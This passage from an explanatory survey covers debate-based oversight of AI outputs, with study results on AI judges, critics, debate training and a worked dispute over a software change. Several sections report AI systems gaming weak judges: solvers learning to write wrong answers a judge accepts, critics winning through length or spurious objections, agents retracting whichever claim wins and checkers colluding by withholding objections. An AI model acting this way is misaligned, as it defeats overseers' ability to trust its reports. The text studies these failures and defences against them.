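The experiment also shows that a single persuasive adviser can mislead judges who start with the right answer. When the consultant argued for the wrong answer, only 49% of these judges still had the right one at the end.

### A weaker model in place of a person

Human judges are too slow and expensive to supervise every step of training, so developers would like to use a weaker model instead. The October 2026 study therefore repeated its debates with AI judges. In one version, each model answered before and after the debate. In another, its instructions also gave it a general belief, which was true in half the cases and false in the rest. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

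| Judge | Right before and after, no assigned belief | Right before and after, assigned belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% → 79% | 52% → 51% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% → 90%* | 52% → 53% |
| GPT-4o | 86% → 85% | 54% → 61%* |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% → 96% | 53% → 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% → 91% | 50% → 60%* |

The study's title is too sweeping for these figures, since three of the ten changes are significant improvements and none is a significant decline. The small open models did worse. Reading the debate lowered Gemma-3-4b's accuracy from 72% to about 48%, which is no better than guessing.

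Without an assigned belief, all five models in the table were also right far more often than people were after a debate. The models had probably learned many of the answers in training, so debate could add little. Using one of them as the judge instead of a person would have raised accuracy on these questions, but the gain would have come from facts the model had already learned. A judge of systems more capable than itself cannot count on having learned the relevant facts.

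The assigned beliefs were meant to remove this advantage, but they are a poor imitation of human conviction. The instructions told the model to answer from a given point of view but also to revise it for a strong enough reason. A model that stuck to a false belief may have been unpersuaded or just obeying the first instruction. Among judges assigned a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 went from 13% right to 8%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 4% to 20%. Rahman and colleagues instead found that models judged better when given the backgrounds and beliefs of real participants. These models reached 79% after debate, compared with 70% for people and 70% for models without such a persona.

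Adding more AI judges did not make up for a weak one either. Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered the group's accuracy from 49% to 44%, because judges in the minority tended to give in whether or not they were right. Copies of one model also share its mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence. Discussion helped only in panels of seven drawn from different models with different personas, where accuracy rose from 58% to 64%.

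A developer therefore cannot assume that debate will help an AI judge because it helped human judges. The model has to be tested separately on questions with known answers, and it has to judge more accurately with the debate than without it. These questions also depend on facts rather than long chains of reasoning, so a model that passed might still be misled by obfuscated arguments.

### Can a model follow the structure of a debate?

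An AI judge has to identify which argument answers which. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can do this by comparing their rankings of arguments with scores calculated from argument graphs. Unlike Dung's graphs, these contain supports as well as attacks. The scoring method, QuAD, gives each argument a number between 0 and 1 instead of accepting or rejecting it.

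Every argument starts at 0.5. If its attackers have scores a₁, a₂ and so on, its own score falls to

0.5 × (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × …

If it has supporters with scores s₁, s₂ and so on, it rises to

1 − 0.5 × (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × …

An argument with both attackers and supporters gets the average of the two results. The calculation begins with arguments that nothing attacks or supports and works inwards, so it requires a graph without loops. In the London dispute, suppose Jan's testimony attacks the sighting but not the reverse, and Jan's motive to lie attacks the testimony. The motive scores 0.5, the testimony 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the sighting 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. The sighting recovers some of its strength because the motive weakens the testimony against it.

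The researchers gave four models only the text of each argument, in the order of the debate, and asked them to rank the arguments from strongest to weakest. They measured agreement with Spearman's ρ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Debates | Arguments per debate | ρ with a plain request | ρ with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online pro-and-con debates | 13 on average | 0.11 | 0.46 |
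| *Twelve Angry Men*, act 1 | 39 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| *Twelve Angry Men*, act 2 | 33 | −0.02 | 0.28 |
| *Twelve Angry Men*, act 3 | 11 | 0.25 | 0.43 |

When the prompt simply asked for a ranking, the models' rankings showed almost no agreement with the calculated ones. Explaining the method through examples brought moderate agreement, which was highest for GPT-4o, at 0.54 on the online debates. Agreement was lower in long debates and when the researchers changed the order of the arguments. An argument's length and position also biased the models, though better prompts reduced both biases.

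Low agreement with QuAD doesn't always mean that a model judged badly. Since every argument starts at 0.5, QuAD ignores the arguments' content. A silly argument that nobody answered scores 0.5, more than a good one with a single weak objection. A model that sensibly ranked the silly argument last would get a lower agreement score. The four models, which also included Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3, are now old, and newer ones may do much better. The result still casts doubt on using an untested model to decide who won a long exchange.

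### When a critic helps an AI judge

A judge that can check one decisive objection doesn't have to rank a whole debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. The judge saw the whole problem and a proposed solution, then a critic said whether it agreed with the solution and why. Unlike in most earlier experiments, nobody had to defend an answer they disagreed with. The last column gives the gain in macro-F1 over consultancy, in points out of 100.

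| Task | Debaters | Judge | Problems the judge can solve alone | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65% | 14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59% | 1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52% | −0.2 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 29% | 15.7 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | 14.0 |

Only the three double-digit gains are statistically significant. Gemini 3 Flash gained a lot even though it could solve only one puzzle in eight, so the ability to solve the problem was evidently not what mattered. In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. For code, the critic might name an input on which the program fails, and the judge could work through that input. In the two other pairs, the critic was no better than the judge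 at this, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's opinion without testing it.

Debate helped mainly because judges approved fewer wrong solutions. Approving a wrong solution is the error that matters most in training, because it rewards a model for being wrong. Further rounds of rebuttal made no difference. The explanation remains a hypothesis because there were only five pairs, and the successful ones were also the most capable. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, later added mathematics problems and instead described the condition as a minimum level of capability in the judge.

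### Training debaters to win

Almost all of these debaters were ordinary models prompted to debate. The original proposal was to train debaters by rewarding them for winning, which gives them a strong incentive to look for the judge's weaknesses. An early attempt at such training did not make judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) later reported that it did improve their accuracy on reading comprehension.

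In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training with less compute by generating many solutions to a problem and selecting those that a weak judge liked best. On some programming problems, stronger selection made the judge approve more often but made the solutions correct less often. Letting a critic speak before the judge decided reversed this. Also selecting the most effective critiques brought no measurable further gain, although 28 questions may have been too few to detect a small one.

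Kenton, Janzer and colleagues ran the full training on competition-style mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). A model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family learned both to solve problems and to criticise solutions, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged. The solver's reward was the share of eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic received the rest. The researchers used the known correct answers only to measure the results.

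When the solver trained without a critic, it soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed about as reliable as before, and the solver kept its accuracy for many more training steps.

| Training signal | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6% |
| The judge after hearing a critic | 74.7% |
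| The known right answers | 77.3% |

The critic thus closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's opinion and training on the truth. It raised the best score by only two points. Avoiding the later decline matters more in practice, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

The result depended on a word limit. In early trials without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on nearly every problem, right or wrong, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but kept the critic from explaining complicated errors. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to exploiting the judge by default. They also note that in concurrent work on easier problems, the critic learned to persuade the judge with spurious objections, even as the solutions improved.

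Rules derived from the theorems do not automatically prevent such failures. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models in prover-estimator debate on long reading tasks. They report misaligned incentives, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

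## What dialogue rules could add to the oversight of AI outputs

Suppose an AI agent, the writer, has changed an online shop's software and claims that the change is safe to merge into the version that customers use. A second agent, the checker, disputes this, and a person judges. The change deletes the "region" column from the shop's main customer database because the shop itself no longer uses it, but a separate billing program uses the column to work out sales tax.

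### One dispute and four changes of verdict

In this invented case, the three parties start with the beliefs below. "The copy" is a second version of the database that other programs can read without slowing down the shop.

| | Facts | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | The tests passed. A script rebuilds the copy from the main database every night. The copy keeps columns that the main database has lost. | If the tests passed ⇒ the change is safe. If a program reads only the copy ⇒ deletions in the main database don't harm it. |
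| Checker | The billing program reads the region column. | If a program reads a deleted column ⇒ the change is not safe. |
| Judge | The billing program reads only the copy. | If the tests passed ⇒ the change is safe. If a program reads a deleted column ⇒ the change is not safe. If a script rebuilds the copy every night → the copy loses every column that the main database has lost. |

The judge gives the rule about deleted columns priority over the rule about tests. The next table shows the dialogue, with W for the writer's moves and C for the checker's. An argument adds its premises, including any rule the speaker states, to the speaker's commitment store.

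| Move | Writer's store | Checker's store | Judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1: claim safe | safe | empty | Undecided |
| C2: why safe | safe | empty | Undecided |
| W3: safe since tests passed | safe, tests | empty | Safe |
| C4: question: does a script rebuild the copy every night? | safe, tests | empty | Safe |
| W5: claim rebuild | safe, tests, rebuild | empty | Safe |
| C6: not safe since billing reads the column | safe, tests, rebuild | billing | Not safe |
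| W7: so what, since deletions don't harm programs that read only the copy | safe, tests, rebuild, copy rule | billing | Safe |
| C8: why copy rule | safe, tests, rebuild, copy rule | billing | Safe |
| W9: copy rule since the copy keeps deleted columns | safe, tests, rebuild, copy rule, keep | billing | Safe |
| C10: resolve rebuild and keep | safe, tests, rebuild, copy rule, keep | billing | Undecided |

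At C6, the checker supplies a fact the judge lacks, which is that a program reads the column. The judge already believes that deleting a column is unsafe if some program reads it. At W7, the writer supplies a rule the judge lacks. The judge already knows that the billing program reads only the copy, a fact neither agent has mentioned, and the rule makes that fact relevant.

C10 puts two of the writer's answers side by side without adding a fact or a rule. The writer has said that a script rebuilds the copy every night and that the copy keeps deleted columns, and by the judge's third rule these can't both be true. A judge who drew every inference would have changed the verdict at W9, but a person who read W5 forty pages earlier might need the checker to point out the conflict.

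Dung's calculation gives the same verdicts. Let T be the argument from the tests, B the argument from the billing program and K the argument from the copy. After W7, K attacks B and B attacks T, so the grounded extension is {K, T} and the judge accepts that the change is safe. The nightly rebuild then adds a fourth argument, N, that the copy will lose the column. N and K attack each other with equal strength, because both rest on the writer's word. Every argument now has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty and the judge can accept neither "safe" nor "not safe".

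The writer must retract one of its two answers. Retracting "keep" leaves B unanswered and loses the case, while retracting "rebuild" restores K and wins it. If the writer's goal is to win, it will retract "rebuild", regardless of which answer is false.

### What each rule prevents

*Required replies* prevent evasion. After C2, the writer has to say what its claim rests on or give it up. Some experimenters already ask for this in their prompts. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) tells debaters to address every major opposing argument and treat dropped arguments as conceded, and warns them that self-contradiction damages credibility. But somebody has to decide whether a debater dropped an argument, and the study's jury of AI judges was unanimous in only 38.3% of its decisions. If each move states its type and its target, a program can list the unanswered challenges, though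 it can't tell whether an answer is any good.

*Commitment stores* make it harder for an agent to shift position unnoticed. In *The Consistency Illusion*, Wang and Yang (2026) tested something similar with groups of three language models answering medical questions. They compared free-form debate with a version in which each model had to state a claim, name the medical fact that supported it, and say whether it agreed with specific claims by the others.

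In free debate, models that agreed on an answer contradicted each other less after talking, but their reasoning became less similar. Wang and Yang conclude that the models were dropping awkward steps without adopting a shared explanation. Structured debate made their reasoning more similar and stopped them from adopting the majority's answer with no reasoning. It also exposed conflicts. Among the 50 correct answers with the least aligned reasoning, the number resting on contradictory premises rose from 2 to 12 on one set of questions and from 1 to 15 on the other.

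None of this made the answers more accurate. Accuracy fell by 2.4 points on both question sets with one model and by 6 points with another, though chance could explain these differences. Overseers get a record in which contradictions are easier to find, but somebody still has to act on them.

*Relevance* limits padding. The writer is ahead after W3, so Prakken's strict rule would stop it from adding a second and third batch of test results. The writer could still put four hundred pages of results into W3 itself, so a length limit is also necessary, as it was when Kenton and colleagues trained critics. Strict relevance can also exclude useful moves. Prakken's protocol would forbid C4, which neither attacks nor surrenders to anything, but the checker could not have exposed the contradiction without it. A compromise would be to allow each side a fixed number of free questions.

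*Letting the opponent supply exceptions* partly counters selective disclosure, where a persuader tells the truth but not all of it. Everything in W3 is true, and a protocol without counterarguments, such as Walton and Krabbe's, would let the checker dispute only the test results or the link from tests to safety. The checker needs to be able to grant both and still bring up the billing program. It also needs access to the shop's other programs, because it would know of no exception if it saw only what the writer chose to show it.

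*A recorded argument graph* lets people audit the decision later. If the judge had stopped at W9 and billing had failed the next week, the graph would have shown that the approval depended on the copy rule, which in turn depended on "keep". *Rashomon Memory* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) uses an attack graph in this way for agents that interpret the same event differently. In its example, one agent remembers a discount for a client as building trust, and another remembers it as a costly precedent. The graph determines which interpretation the system reports and shows why it rejected the others. If the agents' attacks leave no winner, the system reports the disagreement.

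Readers may also want to change such a graph. *ArgLLM-App* (2026) displays a language model's arguments for and against a claim as a graph, and lets the user add a supporting or attacking argument at any point. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) proposes dialogue games in which people ask an agent "why" questions to find faults and "what-if" questions to see how different knowledge or norms would have changed its behaviour. For example, an auditor could ask the writer what it would have concluded if the copy had lost the column.

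### Who loses when nobody can settle a point

Suppose the writer retracts "rebuild" and the checker adopts it, citing a comment in the copying script. The writer cites a design document that contradicts the comment. The judge finds the comment and the document equally convincing but still has to decide.

Courts face this situation all the time, and they decide it by the *burden of proof*. Prakken and Sartor, in *Formalising arguments about the burden of persuasion*, separate three burdens:

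- The *burden of production* determines who must offer evidence on an issue at a given point.
- The *burden of persuasion* determines who loses on an issue if the evidence is still balanced at the end.
- The *tactical burden* falls on whoever would probably lose if the proceedings stopped now. No law assigns it, and it can pass back and forth with each new argument.

In the software dispute, C6 puts the tactical burden on the writer and W7 passes it to the checker. The burden of persuasion decides the case when the script and the design document cancel each other out. If the writer has to prove that the copy keeps the column, its answer to the billing problem fails and the judge refuses the change. If the checker has to prove that the copy doesn't keep the column, the judge approves the change.

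In most logics of this kind, the proponent has to prove everything, because a counterargument succeeds as soon as it raises a doubt. The law can divide the burden of proof between the parties. In a manslaughter trial, the prosecution has to prove the killing and the intent. If the defendant claims self-defence, the defence usually has to produce some evidence of it, and the prosecution then has to persuade the court that it wasn't self-defence. But in a Dutch or Italian contract case, a party who claims to have been insane when accepting an offer has to produce evidence of it and also loses if the evidence on each side is equally strong.

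Prakken and Sartor describe an Italian dispute in which this difference changed the result. Mr L. possessed archaeological items that belonged to the state unless somebody had found them before a law of 1909 took effect. Nobody could establish when they were found. The criminal court acquitted him of theft, since an accused person doesn't have to prove his innocence. The state then sued for the items in a civil court and won, because there the possessor had to prove that they were found before the law took effect.

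### A formal judge

The persuasion protocols described so far have no role for a judge. Prakken (2008), in *A Formal Model of Adjudication Dialogues*, adds one to his framework of attacks and surrenders. The dialogue now has two phases. While the plaintiff and defendant argue, the adjudicator may rule a move inadmissible, assign a burden of production, or end the arguments. In the decision phase, only the adjudicator moves, and does so by adding arguments:

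- a counterargument to a premise that the adjudicator doesn't believe, even if neither party disputed it;
- an undercutting argument against reasoning that seems too weak to support its conclusion;
- a priority argument that ranks one of two conflicting arguments above the other.

An argument stands if the adjudicator says nothing about it. The winner then depends on the status of the plaintiff's main claim, which is determined by the same in-and-out calculation as before.

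Prakken works through a case in which a plaintiff claims 500 euros from a defendant. The defendant admits receiving the goods and not paying but denies signing the contract, and the adjudicator rules that the plaintiff must prove the signature genuine. The plaintiff compares it with three known signatures, and the defendant compares it with a fourth that looks different. The defendant also claims to have been insane at the time and produces a court document. The plaintiff offers a laboratory report that the document is a forgery, but the adjudicator excludes the report because it arrived late. Finally, the plaintiff argues that nobody could have known about the insanity because the defendant looked normal.

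The adjudicator decides that the signature is genuine but that the plaintiff could have checked a court register, so the plaintiff loses. With the laboratory report, the plaintiff would have had a winning strategy. A court may have good reasons to enforce deadlines against the parties, but a person checking an AI's work mainly wants the right answer and should hesitate before adopting a rule that excludes evidence of forgery.

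For the software change, the model would let the judge do more than pick a winner. After C8, the judge could tell the writer to prove its rule about the copy, and in the decision phase it could state why the script outweighs the design document. Those reasons would become part of the recorded graph.

The manslaughter pattern seems the best fit for changes that could do serious damage. The writer first has to support its claim. To block the change, the checker has to name a specific way it could fail and give some evidence for it, so vague doubts aren't enough. The writer then has to persuade the judge that this failure won't happen, and loses if the judge remains unsure.

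How sure the judge should be depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that the change is safe, L the loss from merging an unsafe change, and D the loss from holding back a safe one. Merging has the lower expected loss when

(1 − p) × L < p × D, which means p > L / (L + D).

If a failure is 99 times as bad as a delay, the judge should be more than 99% sure. If a failure is easy to reverse and no worse than the delay, 50% is enough. The judge could then approve a change to an internal tool and refuse a change to the billing database on the same evidence, much as the same evidence led to different results for Mr L.

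The best verdict is often to wait. *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026) examines AI tools for deciding benefit claims, including cases in which a competent official would seek more facts before ruling. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) warns that an AI would undermine procedural justice if it decided on insufficient evidence instead of calling a fact unproven and applying the burden of proof. A court must eventually decide, but a software team can keep the change out until it has run the billing program against a copy without the column. Doing so still places the burden of proof on the writer.

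Burdens of proof also affect obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with errors that nobody can locate. If an unsettled step counts against the side that relies on it, that side can no longer win with such an argument by exhausting the opponent. Prover-estimator debate has a similar effect, but both approaches will reject some true claims whose proofs are too fragile or too long to check.

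### Missing information and missing computation

Persuasion dialogue research and debate theory make different assumptions about what the listener lacks. In *Distinctive features of persuasion and deliberation dialogues*, the agents' beliefs about factual matters differ only in how complete they are, and persuasion fills the gaps. Debate theory assumes a judge who could in principle work out the answer but doesn't have the time. Lechner and colleagues observe that work on scalable oversight treats the AI's advantage over people as largely computational.

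The billing dispute is mostly about missing information, but a judge can also lack the computation needed to check a claim. Suppose the change lets two parts of the program run at the same time, each taking 20 steps. The steps can interleave in about 138 billion ways, and the writer claims that none of them corrupts an order. The judge has read all the code, knows exactly what each step does, and has every fact and rule needed to check the claim, but nobody can go through every case by hand.

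If the checker finds an order of steps that causes damage, it can state those 40 steps and the judge can follow them. If it finds none, a persuasion protocol helps little, because the checker can keep asking why and the writer can keep dividing the cases into groups without the judge ever learning whether the claim is true. Debate protocols address this by specifying which subclaim to follow and how much a failure to refute it proves. Li and colleagues give a guarantee that holds provided a few errors among the subclaims can't overturn the conclusion. The claim that none of the 138 billion orders causes damage fails that condition if it rests on a separate check of each order.

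Neither literature sorts dialogue rules by these two needs, but the example suggests the following division.

| Rule | If the judge lacks a fact or rule | If the judge lacks computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Required replies | Bring out missing premises | Break an argument into steps, which helps if the steps are few |
| Commitment stores | Show who vouched for each premise | Let a program search a long exchange for contradictions |
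| Relevance | May block a useful question | Reduces what the judge has to read |
| Exceptions from the opponent | The main remedy | Help when the exception is short, such as one harmful order of steps |
| Burden of proof | Decides what nobody can find out | Decides what nobody can work out, at the cost of rejecting some true claims |
| Recorded graph | Shows which premises nobody has supported | Lets a program calculate the result once the arguments and attacks are fixed |

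The distinction also matters when reading experiments. Debate has helped judges most in experiments that hid a text from them, and Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, call such hidden information a poor stand-in for a gap in ability. A rule that works well in those experiments may help much less when the judge has all the documents but can't follow the reasoning.

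### The cost of turning text into arguments

All these rules operate on claims, premises and attacks, but people and language models write in paragraphs. Prakken's adjudication model avoids this problem by allowing only fully explicit arguments. Ordinary arguments leave parts unstated, and *Applications of Argumentation-based dialogues* (Xydis, Castagna and colleagues) describes methods that fill the gaps from the speakers' common knowledge. A weak judge and a strong AI may not share enough knowledge for these methods to work.

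Errors in translation can decide a case. If a program labels W7 as a new claim instead of an attack on C6, the billing argument stands and the judge refuses the change. On Robinson and colleagues' platform, a sentence wrongly labelled as conceding the opponent's original claim would end the debate. In Sadowski and Chudziak's system, the attack graph fully determines the result, and this precision may make the result look more trustworthy than it is. A language model writes the graph, and Sadowski and Chudziak call its reliability the central open problem.

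*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) comes closest to testing whether formal argumentation helps a model judge real debates. It uses six collections, including online debates, US Supreme Court cases and Wikipedia discussions about deleting articles. The paper's own method assigns each speaker an agent, which writes arguments from that speaker's point of view. Other components estimate how strong the arguments are, and a formula similar to QuAD combines them.

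| Method | Accuracy over six debate collections |
|---|---|
| An existing method that generates its own arguments (ArgLLM, best version) | 65.7% |
| A language model deciding directly | 74.4% |
| A model built to choose among fixed answers | 77.0% |
| Han and colleagues' method | 78.4% |

Formal structure made the decision worse in one design and slightly better in another. The second design starts its calculation from a separate model's answer, so the graph may have added only a point or two. The "right answers" were mostly who won or what the participants decided, which can differ from what is true.

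Han and colleagues also checked factual claims against retrieved documents. When two documents conflicted, the more credible one attacked the other, and the final model received the grounded extension as advice. In all six settings, one version of this method beat a model that only read the documents. This result fits the division in the table, since fact-checking is largely a problem of missing and conflicting information.

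One answer to the translation problem is to have the agents write typed moves from the start. Wang and Yang's required fields lengthened the models' output by only about 9% and needed no extra model calls. The other side can then dispute a misleading label as it would any other statement. Formalising only the disputed part also saves work. In the software case, that part is one column, one program and one copying script, and the judge can read the rest as ordinary prose.

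### Errors that both agents share

A protocol can expose a disagreement, but it cannot expose a mistake that everyone makes. Suppose the billing program reads the main database once a month, and neither agent nor the judge knows this. No party attacks the premise that the program reads only the copy, so the premise is accepted in every calculation.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often this happens when two models separately judge the same claims. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both accept the same false claim with probability

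p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models have error rates of 10% and 5% on false claims, and their errors are independent, both would be wrong on 0.5% of those claims. A correlation of 0.25, about what the study found for models' answers, raises this to 2.1%. The second model is then about four times as likely to repeat the first one's error, and so fail to catch it.

The study tested 15 open models on five sets of claims. After adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Pairing models from different developers barely helped. When the researchers read the models' internal states instead of their answers, mixing model families lowered the correlation between models from 0.36 to 0.26, but both models still accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs within a family. How often each model erred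 mattered more than whether the two came from the same family.

Gorbett and colleagues also tested a check that resembles a search through a commitment store. They asked models about pairs of opposite statements, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so the check can detect an error without anyone knowing which statement is true. It exposed between 30% and 78% of the models' shared errors, depending on the data. In the remaining cases, both models accepted the false statement and rejected the true one, so the check could not distinguish their error from agreement on the truth.

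Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both found that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, while earlier research on people typically found 0.1 to 0.3. These studies used models that are now old, and none had the models argue with each other.

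Even when the agents agree, a judge can reduce this risk by using the adjudicator's power to attack a premise that neither side disputed, or by testing the premises that the conclusion depends on most. The argument graph helps to identify those premises. For example, logging which databases the billing program reads for a month would settle the point without any argument.

### Collusion

Agents may also withhold objections on purpose. If the checker knows about the billing program but doesn't mention it, the transcript will show a claim, a challenge, a good reason and a concession, with no contradiction or unanswered question. Rewarding the checker for successful objections gives it a reason to speak up, but copies of one model might still coordinate. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that both debate and their own cooperative method are vulnerable to fundamentally dishonest models.

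The remedies have to come from outside the dialogue. A team could plant changes with known faults and count how many the checker reports, although a capable agent might recognise the planted ones. To test whether a debater is avoiding strong strategies, Buhl and colleagues suggest keeping it fixed and training its opponent further. If the debater's reward doesn't fall much, that is some evidence that it was already playing near its best. By the same reasoning, a team could train a new checker against the same writer and see whether it raises objections that the old one never did.

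### When one agent gives in

A concession ends a pure persuasion dialogue, so it matters whether agents concede when they are wrong. Jiang and colleagues studied this with 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. For up to five rounds, the models looked for the point on which their disagreement depended, and each could keep its answer or adopt the other's. A weaker model then gave the final verdict.

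The next table is calculated from the published frequencies of each kind of move.

| Model | Changes from wrong to right, as a share of all its decisions | Changes from right to wrong | Share of changes that were mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.3% | 36.1% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.2% | 24.9% | 54% |
| GLM-4.6 | 43.4% | 22.1% | 34% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 18.9% | 16.2% | 46% |

When Claude Sonnet 4 changed its answer, the change was more often a mistake than a correction. Yet the judge adopted the models' shared answer in 605 of 607 cases, so it exercised almost no judgment of its own. Jiang and colleagues call a shared wrong answer an "agreement trap".

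Their method still did better than debate, with 62.1% of verdicts right on average, compared with 49.2% for debate. Debate did slightly better with stronger judges, and they conclude that cooperation suits weak ones. But the better model of each pair was right 64.6% of the time before any discussion, so a judge who knew which model to trust would have done better by accepting its initial answer.

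Concessions were much more informative when models had to defend false claims to people, especially claims that simple arithmetic could refute. The value of a concession evidently depends on why the agent made it. An overseer can therefore require the agent to give a reason for each concession, and record that reason as another statement to check.

This calls for one amendment to Prakken's adjudication model: the judge should be able to refuse a change that both agents have agreed is safe. Under Prakken's rules, the adjudicator must end the dispute once the defendant concedes the main claim or the plaintiff withdraws it, and cannot alter the outcome. That suits a private lawsuit, which the parties are free to settle, but the writer and the checker don't have that right because the shop's customers bear the consequences.
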